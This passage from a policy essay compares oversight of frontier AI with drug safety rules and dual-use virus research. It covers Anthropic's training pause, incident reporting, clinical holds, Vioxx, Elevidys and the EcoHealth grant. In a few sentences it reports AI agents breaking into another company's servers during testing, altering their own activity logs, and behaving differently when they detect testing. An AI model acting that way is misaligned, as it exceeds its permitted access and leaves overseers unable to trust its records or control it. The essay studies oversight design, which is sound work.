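Anthropic made this decision without a specific finding of danger. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. He said the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

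METR's part in the delay is unclear. A few weeks before the announcement, METR had published its estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted the timing but did not say that the estimate led to the delay. Anthropic may have taken the estimate seriously, but Amodei did not give it as the reason.

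Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay changed. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a trick. METR could settle the question by examining how Anthropic used its computing power during those weeks, but that resembles a check Anthropic dropped from METR's earlier assessment.

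Anthropic has a legal reason to describe the delay honestly. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and American securities law lets investors sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. But that law doesn't oblige Anthropic to finish the delay. The company could change its plans in December as long as it disclosed the change.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%, which suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders. But a single day's trading can't show that they reward caution. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Some buyers may have been betting on how powerful its models were. A halt with no planned end would also test shareholders' patience much more.

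### The race to the top

Amodei believes that companies can spread good practices through competition. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, Amodei writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. The approach works best for the leading company, so Anthropic has a safety argument for staying in front, though Amodei concedes that doing so also speeds up the whole field.

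Dave Karpf, a critic who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, thinks this amounts to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its commitments whenever they get in its way. He argues that monitoring works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and expects that evaluators who do the same work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one.

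Events since Karpf wrote in September partly support both sides. Two months after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI had them too. Its arrangement included rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may slow the movement of staff that worries Karpf. Amodei's theory predicts this kind of imitation, but both companies had signed the White House accord in the meantime, so competition for recruits may not have been the cause. Anthropic's delay is a better answer to Karpf, who had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. Anthropic went ahead with the listing and then announced the delay, which does not appear to have hurt its standing with investors.

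Mowshowitz objects that a race to the top helps only if the leading company's practices are safe enough. If Anthropic's practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, other companies can copy all of them and still build something dangerous. They can also build it sooner, because they are racing to match Anthropic's models too.

Halting is also much harder to spread by example than hiring evaluators. A company that follows a competitor in hiring evaluators gives up little, and recruits can easily see that it has done so. When a competitor stops training, all the other companies gain more from continuing (G in the formula above), because each week gives them a chance to overtake it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

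Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep its own pauses short unless its competitors pause too. Amodei relies on more than example to make them pause. The essay that announced the delay also calls for legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

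## Drug safety: from adverse reaction reports to withdrawal

Drug companies have worked for decades under rules roughly like those Amodei wants for AI. In the United States, a company may not give an experimental drug to people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a chance to object, and may not sell it until the agency approves it. Monitoring, which specialists call pharmacovigilance, becomes the main safeguard only after approval. Doctors, patients and manufacturers then report suspected side effects, and the FDA looks for patterns in the reports.

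Drug surveillance is weak evidence that monitoring can work alone, because regulators must also approve drugs before they are sold. It is much more useful for estimating how long a halt takes after a warning, since researchers have dates for hundreds of drug withdrawals.

### Permission before the first dose

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application. The FDA has 30 days to review it, and the trial can begin after that if the agency does not object (NIH, *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, 2024). But to sell a drug, a company must wait for the FDA's approval, however long that takes. OpenAI's June blueprint resembles the rule for trials, because it would let a developer release a model if government evaluators missed their deadline. A released model can reach millions of people in a day, though, far more than the few dozen volunteers who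 usually take part in a first trial.

The FDA can delay or suspend a trial with an order called a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers, unqualified investigators, and an application without enough information to assess the risks. The last ground lets the FDA stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has no real equivalent, because the Secretary of Commerce would need at least a preliminary determination that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

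The head of the FDA division reviewing the drug normally decides whether to impose a hold, and can do so by telephone. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the company. It must send written reasons within 30 days of imposing the hold. During the hold, no new volunteers may receive the drug, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

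A clinical hold has no expiry date. The company has to answer every deficiency in writing, the FDA has 30 days to review a complete answer, and the trial stays suspended until the agency says it may resume. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders instead put the burden on the official who wants the halt to continue. The FDA can also terminate an application, after which federal regulations (eCFR) require the company to end every trial under it and dispose of the unused drug.

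Clinical holds are the closest parallel in medicine to stopping AI development, but a company under a hold can keep refining its drug and testing it on animals. The same rule for AI would stop a developer from running a model in risky tests or using it for internal work, and might not restrict training at all. Drug regulators can let laboratory work continue because a stored compound doesn't injure anyone, but an AI agent can break into another company while being tested, as OpenAI's did.

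### Seven days and fifteen days

The FDA often learns of a reason for a hold from the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a sponsor must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must report other serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 calendar days of deciding that the information qualifies for reporting.

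Like California's deadline for AI incidents, the 15-day deadline gives a company more time to report if it is slow to reach a conclusion. The 7-day deadline avoids most of this problem for the worst cases.

A sponsor must have some evidence that the drug caused a reaction before reporting it, but one case can be enough for an event such as severe liver injury, which is rare and which drugs are well known to cause. If the event is common in the patients being studied even without the drug, the sponsor must compare groups to see whether it happens more often in people taking the drug. A reaction is "unexpected" if it is more severe than those listed in the brochure for investigators. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes.

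Sponsors must also report significant risks that appear in animal or laboratory tests, even if no patient has been hurt. A similar rule for AI could have required OpenAI to report the server takeover it found on 5 July.

The reports are more useful than the short statements California requires. Each one has to identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. The FDA can demand any further data it considers necessary, and the sponsor must provide it within 15 days. The sponsor must also warn every investigator testing the drug. Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which gives company lawyers one less reason to discourage reporting.

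Reports go to the same FDA division that can order a hold. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act directs incident reports to an official who can stop a model. Copying the Secretary on them would be a simple improvement to the federal bill.

### What approval misses

Even careful trials miss many dangers. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, notes that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of producing even one case.

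Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event after approval. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 public safety communications and only 3 withdrawals.

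Accelerated approval allows a drug to be sold on early evidence while the company gathers more. Cancer drugs approved this way seem to need safety action sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such drugs had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Its count includes ordinary label warnings that Downing and colleagues left out, so the two rates aren't comparable. Withdrawals were again rare, with only two for safety reasons.

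These results support the case for AI monitoring. Pre-approval checks alone would have left about a third of new drugs on sale with a risk that nobody had properly described. In nearly every case, regulators warned people about the risk rather than withdrawing the drug. An AI regulator that received good reports would probably also spend most of its time on fixes.

### Finding a signal in the reports

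The FDA processed about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food before it merged its databases this year. The agency says the new system publishes reports in real time, while the old ones published them quarterly. Outside researchers can therefore look for dangers the agency has missed, which they can't do with California's AI incident reports because those are confidential.

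Nobody can read millions of reports closely, so analysts use statistics to decide which ones deserve attention. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple test with data from Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected reactions. Analysts use the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, to check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

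Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

Liver failure accounts for 5% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. Here it is about 60, so drug X easily meets the criteria.

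A PRR of 5 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure five times as likely, because the table counts only reports, not how many people took the drug without any trouble. The ratio may be high because doctors prescribe drug X mainly to people whose livers are already failing, or because a news story prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that it is not certain that the product caused a reported event.

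The ratio can also hide a real danger. Suppose patients file 1,600 extra reports of nausea about drug X. Liver failure now makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the PRR falls to 1. The signal disappears even though just as many patients have liver failure.

When Evans and colleagues tried the test on 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, around 80 signals, needed further investigation. The test is good at reducing a large number of reports to a manageable list, which people still have to review.

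FDA staff enter a new signal in a tracking system, publish it in a quarterly list and begin a review. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found that it causes the harm. After the review, the agency may do nothing, ask for more data, require a new warning, restrict how doctors use the drug, or suspend or withdraw it.

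Some alarms turn out to be false. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. Its preliminary review found no link, but there were too few cases to be sure. The agency then combined data from 91 trials covering 107,910 patients and separately studied the insurance records of more than 2.2 million people with diabetes. Neither analysis showed an increased risk, and in January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove a warning that the weight-loss versions had carried since approval (FDA, 2026). The investigation took two and a half years, and patients could keep taking the drugs throughout. A rule that halted sales on the first cluster of reports would have denied many people a useful medicine because of a risk that the later studies did not find.

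### The missing reports and the long wait

Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. For *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked hard for reactions, for example by going through patients' records. They then calculated how many of these reactions had also been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% had not. The figure was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues still called under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

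Drug surveillance can work despite underreporting because so many people take part. Suppose a drug seriously injures 100 patients, each with a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 6% chance of reporting the case. The chance that the regulator receives at least three reports, the minimum for a signal, is about 94%. If the same 100 events happened inside one AI company, a single decision about what counts as an incident could prevent the government from learning about any of them.

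Even after a harmful reaction is reported, withdrawing the drug can take years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew in at least one country, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years, and a quarter took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years.

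Doctors and regulators noticed and reported harm sooner for newer drugs, but withdrawals did not come faster. The time spent judging the reports, then ordering and carrying out withdrawals, did not shrink to match. This suggests that better AI incident reporting would not by itself produce quicker halts.

Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of delays among drugs launched after 1960, even though their sample should make recent delays look artificially short. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear in the sample only if it was withdrawn within about nine years.

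Deaths did not reliably speed up the withdrawal of drugs. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs whose withdrawal was linked to deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years.

Some of this delay was reasonable. The first report of a reaction may be one ambiguous case in a medical journal, and both studies leave out drugs that regulators investigated and rightly kept on sale. But regulators often acted without waiting for proof. In 71% of the 462 withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was case reports, which can't establish how often a drug causes harm. Regulators also disagreed with one another, and 179 of the products left the market in only one country. Much of the delay seems to have come from deciding how much evidence was enough.

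### Vioxx and the power to change a label

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. In March 2000 it announced the results of a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those taking Vioxx had four to five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was damaging hearts or naproxen was protecting them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

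The FDA wanted the label to describe the heart risk, but it had to negotiate the wording with Merck, and the new label did not appear until April 2002. In 2005 an FDA official told a Senate committee that the agency had no authority to dictate the text of a label.

A second trial, in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps, compared Vioxx with a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after it announced the first trial's results. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal. The following year, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

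Ordinary side-effect reports were unlikely to show whether the painkiller caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial with the right comparison group was needed to show the difference in heart attack rates.

The FDA did have the power to take a drug off the market. It could start proceedings to withdraw a drug's approval, and the Secretary of Health could suspend a drug immediately as an imminent hazard, although that has happened only once, to the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The agency lacked a lesser power suited to a serious but disputed risk until Congress created one in 2007. The FDA can now tell a company to change a drug's label in response to new safety information. The company has 30 days to propose wording or object, discussions normally last no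 more than another 30, and the agency can then order the change.

The Vioxx case is a good argument for the partial orders in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary restrict particular uses of a model. An official who can only request voluntary changes or ban a product outright will probably keep making requests for a long time.

### Makena and the right to a hearing

A regulator can have the evidence and the legal authority to act and still take years to do so, as the FDA did with Makena. The FDA gave this injection accelerated approval in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer confirm the benefit in another trial. That trial, in about 1,700 women, failed. The company announced in March 2019 that 11.0% of the women on Makena had given birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on the placebo, and that babies in the Makena group were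 no healthier.

- **October 2019:** An advisory committee votes 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawal.
- **October 2020:** The FDA's drug centre proposes to withdraw approval, and the manufacturer asks for a hearing.
- **October 2022:** The FDA holds the hearing. Its advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market.
- **March 2023:** The manufacturer offers to withdraw the drug over several months.
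- **April 2023:** The FDA withdraws approval with immediate effect, just over four years after the failed trial.

The problem was a lack of benefit, not a newly discovered injury, so officials were under less pressure than they would have been after a string of deaths. The case for withdrawal was also open to real dispute in 2019. No other drug was approved for the same use, and the manufacturer argued that the women in the new trial, most of whom lived outside the United States, had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the original trial. The close first vote suggests this argument had some force.

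The two years between the proposal and the hearing are harder to defend, because women kept receiving injections that probably did nothing for them. The FDA had to complete a formal procedure while the manufacturer kept selling the drug. In December 2022 Congress replaced that procedure with quicker steps, such as a written appeal, for drugs with accelerated approval. Legislators writing AI laws can avoid the same mistake by deciding whether a model stays in use during an appeal. The FRONTIER Act would keep the model suspended for up to 45 days under a provisional order, which would give the developer more reason to hurry than the regulator.

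### Elevidys and the request that a company refused

In July 2025 the FDA issued both an order and a request to Sarepta Therapeutics on the same day. Sarepta sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta (2025) says it stopped shipping the drug for patients who could not walk in June.

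A third patient, an adult in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, then died of liver failure. According to Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025), the company told the FDA on 20 June that the patient's condition was life-threatening and reported the death on 3 July. The public learned of it from the press about two weeks later.

On 18 July the FDA announced a clinical hold on Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the adult patient had. The hold came 28 days after the first report and 15 days after the death, and Sarepta had to comply with it. The FDA also asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for boys who could still walk, and the company refused.

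*Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025), from AABB, an association for blood and cell therapies, notes that all three patients had received treatments carried by the same type of modified virus. Sarepta argued that the therapy in the trial differed in the disease it treated, its dose and its manufacturing process. AI regulators will face a similar question about whether a problem with one product counts against related ones when a model misbehaves and its developer has already built several others from it.

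Sarepta (2025) ended its refusal after three days, announcing on 21 July a voluntary pause on all American shipments from the close of business the next day. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company wanted to keep a good working relationship with the regulator. That relationship mattered to Sarepta because the FDA was reviewing the drug's new label, had just closed the company's trials and would decide whether any of its future products could go on sale. OpenAI was in much the same position when the US government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, though the FDA's powers were far better defined.

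The full pause was short. The FDA and the Brazilian authorities concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys, and shipments for patients who could walk had resumed by 30 July (AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025). In November the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure and removed patients who can't walk from the approved uses (AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy*, 2025). Sarepta planned to publish data by the end of 2026 on whether an added immune-suppressing drug could make treatment safer for these patients (BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD gene therapy staves off disease three years after treatment*).

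In hindsight, the FDA may have gone too far by including the boys who could walk in the halt it requested. But they lost access for only about a week, and the agency could narrow the halt because it knew which patients had died. This is a fairly encouraging example of officials imposing a halt quickly and then correcting it.

### How far the comparison reaches

Parts of this system would suit released AI models well. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and they could report harmful behaviour to a public database just as patients report side effects. Analysts could calculate a PRR for each model to check, for instance, whether dangerous medical advice made up an unusually large share of the complaints about it. The same problems with publicity and missing reports would arise, but investigators could still use the list to decide where to look.

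But when a model stays inside a company, few people see it at work, and nearly all of them have the same employer. Some of the records may also be false, since OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own activity logs. Drug regulators have to deal with careless doctors and sometimes with dishonest companies, but not with products that can alter the records.

AI developers do have an advantage with comparison groups. They can run a model and its predecessor through the same task thousands of times, which no one could do with patients. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. For behaviour that shows up in tests, the evidence could be better than anything the FDA had on Vioxx. It is less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and there are no past cases to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened.

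The biggest difference between drugs and AI is that drugs injure people one at a time, so even a late withdrawal protects everyone who hasn't yet had the reaction. Elevidys treatment for boys who couldn't walk stopped after two deaths. A patient who stops taking a drug is usually out of danger before long, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. If the first serious AI accident kills thousands of people, a system that relies on accidents to reveal dangers will be too late to save them.

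The rules for drug trials are a better template for that kind of danger than the rules for drugs on sale, because trial rules let officials act on a warning sign or on missing information. Applying them also takes a lot of skilled staff. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees to help pay for its reviewers, and AI developers could easily afford similar fees. California's emergency office would need that money before it could judge within 30 days whether a developer's answer was good enough to let a model run again.

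## Dual-use research: self-reporting, growth limits and funding pauses

Drug regulators can learn from patients a drug has injured, but officials who oversee research on dangerous viruses need to act earlier, because the first person infected in a laboratory accident could start an epidemic. These officials rely heavily on the scientists doing the research, who are usually the first to know when an experiment produces something unexpected.

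Dual-use research is work whose results could be used to fight a disease or to cause one. The best-known case began in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily among them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

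The government objected only when the papers were on their way to publication. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the moratorium and ended it after a year. By then the board had changed its mind and both papers were in print.

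As far as anyone knows, the moratorium held, although no official had ordered it. Few laboratories could do the work, and the leading ones had all signed, so nobody expected to fall behind a rival. But the researchers stopped only after both teams had finished the experiments that caused the alarm.

### Who decides that research is dangerous

The United States has since written several sets of rules for this kind of research. The current one, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven results, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that could produce such a result needs a review before the government will fund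 it.

An application goes through four steps:

1. The scientist decides whether the proposed work meets either definition and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution analyse the risks and benefits. An official there certifies every application as accurate, whether or not the scientist has flagged it.
3. The funding agency checks the scientists' declarations and looks for risky work they missed. It sends the flagged projects it is considering to a single national review body.
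4. The review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides whether to fund the project.

Anyone who wants federal money for this research needs approval before starting. If the review body takes longer than 90 days, the project waits, whereas a drug trial can start if the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

The policy also covers research already under way. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. No American AI law in force requires a developer to stop when it reports an incident.

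This process depends on the scientist flagging the project in the first place. A scientist who does so faces months of delay and may lose the grant, but might never be questioned about a project left unflagged. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is harmless, so at least three-quarters will go unaudited. Funding agencies are supposed to read every declaration, but they will be reading the applicant's own description of the work. An honest scientist can also misjudge the risk, because they don't yet know what the experiment will show.

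The penalties may make up for some of this. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-sciences funding. A large American medical school can receive several hundred million dollars a year from NIH, so even a small chance of losing it should worry a university more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million worries an AI company. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A junior researcher who knows a declaration is false therefore has a financial reason to report it.

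### Research on private money

The government enforces these rules mainly by withholding grants, so it has little leverage over a company that has never received one. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures but does not require it, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Some existing regulation applies regardless of funding, such as the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins. But a privately funded laboratory working with an unlisted virus could fall outside both systems.

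A university with many federal grants can still do some research without federal money. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported making a hybrid of two strains of the covid virus. An NIH official complained that the team had not made its plans clear to the agency. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them. It also said that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. The 2026 policy requires universities to tell their main federal funder about potentially dangerous privately funded research, but only once a year.

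Funding pauses like those used in dual-use research would work poorly for frontier AI, because developers spend mostly their investors' and customers' money. A government that could only withhold grants would have almost no power over them, so an AI pause would need a law or an agreement among the companies.

### The pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for some gain-of-function research. Federal laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu that year, which revived worries about H5N1. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The government refused to fund new projects of this kind and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying them, according to *The National Institutes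 of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH.

According to press reports from the end of the pause, it stopped 21 projects, 10 of which NIH exempted before it ended. Some of the first exemptions went to researchers trying to develop a laboratory animal for testing MERS treatments. At the time, MERS was killing about a third of the people known to have caught it, so halting that work had an obvious downside.

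Exempting nearly half the projects can mean that the pause was too broad or that the exemptions worked well, and both are probably partly true. Officials had to draw the boundary quickly, without studying each project in detail. They could then correct it one project at a time, while the other 11 stayed on hold.

The pause was to last until the government had a better way of reviewing the research, which took more than three years. The White House published guidance for the new system on 9 January 2017, and HHS took until 19 December to turn it into a working framework and lift the pause. Scientists spent those last eleven months waiting for one department to write its procedures, and anyone setting conditions for ending an AI pause should expect a similar delay.

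### The panel that saw three proposals

The new framework, P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), replaced a temporary halt with case-by-case review. If a funding agency reasonably anticipated that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it had to refer the project to a panel of experts from several fields at HHS. The panel assessed the risks and benefits using eight criteria and advised the agency, which made the final decision.

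By January 2023 the panel had reviewed only three proposals. It could review only what the funding agency sent it, and the agency had already decided that the research was worth funding. The low count may therefore reflect how few proposals the agency referred, rather than how little of this research was going on. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute were told to "err on the side of inclusion" when passing proposals to an internal committee, which could then recommend referring them to HHS.

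The HHS Office of Inspector General describes how this worked for one grant in 2020. On 30 April, NIH staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pandemic pathogens in an application from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases spreading from animals to people. They asked EcoHealth for more information the next day, received it on 5 May, and decided on 7 May that no further action was necessary. The application never reached the internal committee or the HHS panel. The Inspector General did not assess the science, so the staff may have been right. But they relied on the applicant's own explanation, and nobody outside the funding agency checked their conclusion.

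In the same month as the Inspector General's report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that unclear policy could let risky research go ahead without appropriate oversight. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended widening the definition of research that needed review.

### A stop rule written by the grantee

An earlier NIH grant to EcoHealth, which began in May 2014, funded research on the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016 NIH staff read a progress report and told EcoHealth that some of the work might fall under the funding pause.

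EcoHealth answered that the viruses it proposed to make were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also promised that if any of them grew beyond certain limits, it would immediately stop all experiments with that virus, inform NIH and help decide what to do next. In July NIH ruled that the pause did not apply and made EcoHealth's promise to stop and notify the agency a condition of the grant.

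For this project, monitoring with a stop rule replaced a pause, and EcoHealth, the organisation being monitored, had proposed the rule. SB 53 works similarly when an AI developer writes stopping conditions into its own safety framework. EcoHealth's rule was stricter than most AI frameworks because it had numerical limits, a duty to stop and named officials to notify.

NIH rewrote the terms in June 2018, after the pause had ended. As the HHS Office of Inspector General describes them, the new terms required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if a virus's growth exceeded that of the original strain by more than one log, and warned that further work might need HHS review. They no longer required it to stop. One log is a factor of ten, so the limit was:

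log₁₀(growth of new virus ÷ growth of original virus) > 1

If the original strain reached a level of 1 million, for example, a new virus would cross the limit at anything above 10 million.

The grant then went as follows:

- **Late September 2019:** EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year falls due. NIH's procedures require staff to chase a late report within 30 days, but nobody does.
- **19 April 2020:** NIH tells EcoHealth to stop sending money to the Wuhan institute, citing concerns that the institute may have been involved in the release of the covid virus.
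- **24 April 2020:** NIH terminates the whole grant.
- **8 July 2020:** NIH withdraws the termination and suspends the grant instead.
- **23 July 2021:** NIH asks for the missing progress report.
- **3 August 2021:** EcoHealth submits it. NIH concludes from it that a virus passed the growth limit.
- **5 November 2021:** NIH asks for the Wuhan institute's notebooks and original data. EcoHealth forwards the request, and by December 2022 it has had no reply.

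NIH took 22 months to ask for the report, which EcoHealth supplied 11 days later. The information was supposed to prompt a decision about whether to stop the work, but it arrived more than a year after NIH had suspended the grant for other reasons. NIH has said it does not believe the experiment had any connection with the covid pandemic.

### EcoHealth's account

EcoHealth disputes most of this. In its reply, printed with the Inspector General's report, it says its staff uploaded the fifth-year report in July 2019, two months early. It says the online system locked it out after NIH renewed the grant on 24 July, before it could submit the report. Its staff say NIH did not answer their questions or return their calls. The Inspector General found a draft in the system from that month, but no evidence of a complete upload or of any correspondence about technical trouble.

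EcoHealth also says it had already reported the experiment in its fourth-year report, which it sent to NIH in April 2018 and followed with a phone call in July. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. The Inspector General agreed with NIH that a yearly progress report does not count as immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it.

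Monitoring failed on either account. If NIH is right, the grantee did not report a result it was required to report immediately. If EcoHealth is right, the funder had the result in spring 2018 and did not react for more than three years.

Part of the dispute is about how to measure growth against the limit. EcoHealth says that virologists normally count infectious virus, while the experiment counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include dead and incomplete virus. By that argument, nobody had measured the kind of growth the limit referred to. EcoHealth adds that the difference appeared early in the experiment but was gone by the end, and that the number of mice was small. The Inspector General took no position on the science.

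Although the trigger was a specific number, a factor of ten, the two sides were still arguing about it years later because the terms did not specify what to measure or when. AI developers' thresholds are usually less precise, so they would probably lead to the same argument.

NIH had one advantage over AI regulators, because it controlled the money and could suspend the grant with a letter. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had terminated the grant "for convenience", which federal rules did not accept as a reason, and had not told EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had to withdraw the termination after eleven weeks. It also seems to have learned from the earlier grant's terms, since the new grant it gave EcoHealth in June 2020 again required the organisation to stop work as well as report if experiments had certain results. HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five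 years in January 2025.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would have replaced P3CO and the older dual-use rules with a single system. Scientists and their institutions would have identified risky work, and a government department would have reviewed the most dangerous projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, in which he called for a replacement within 120 days and directed agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

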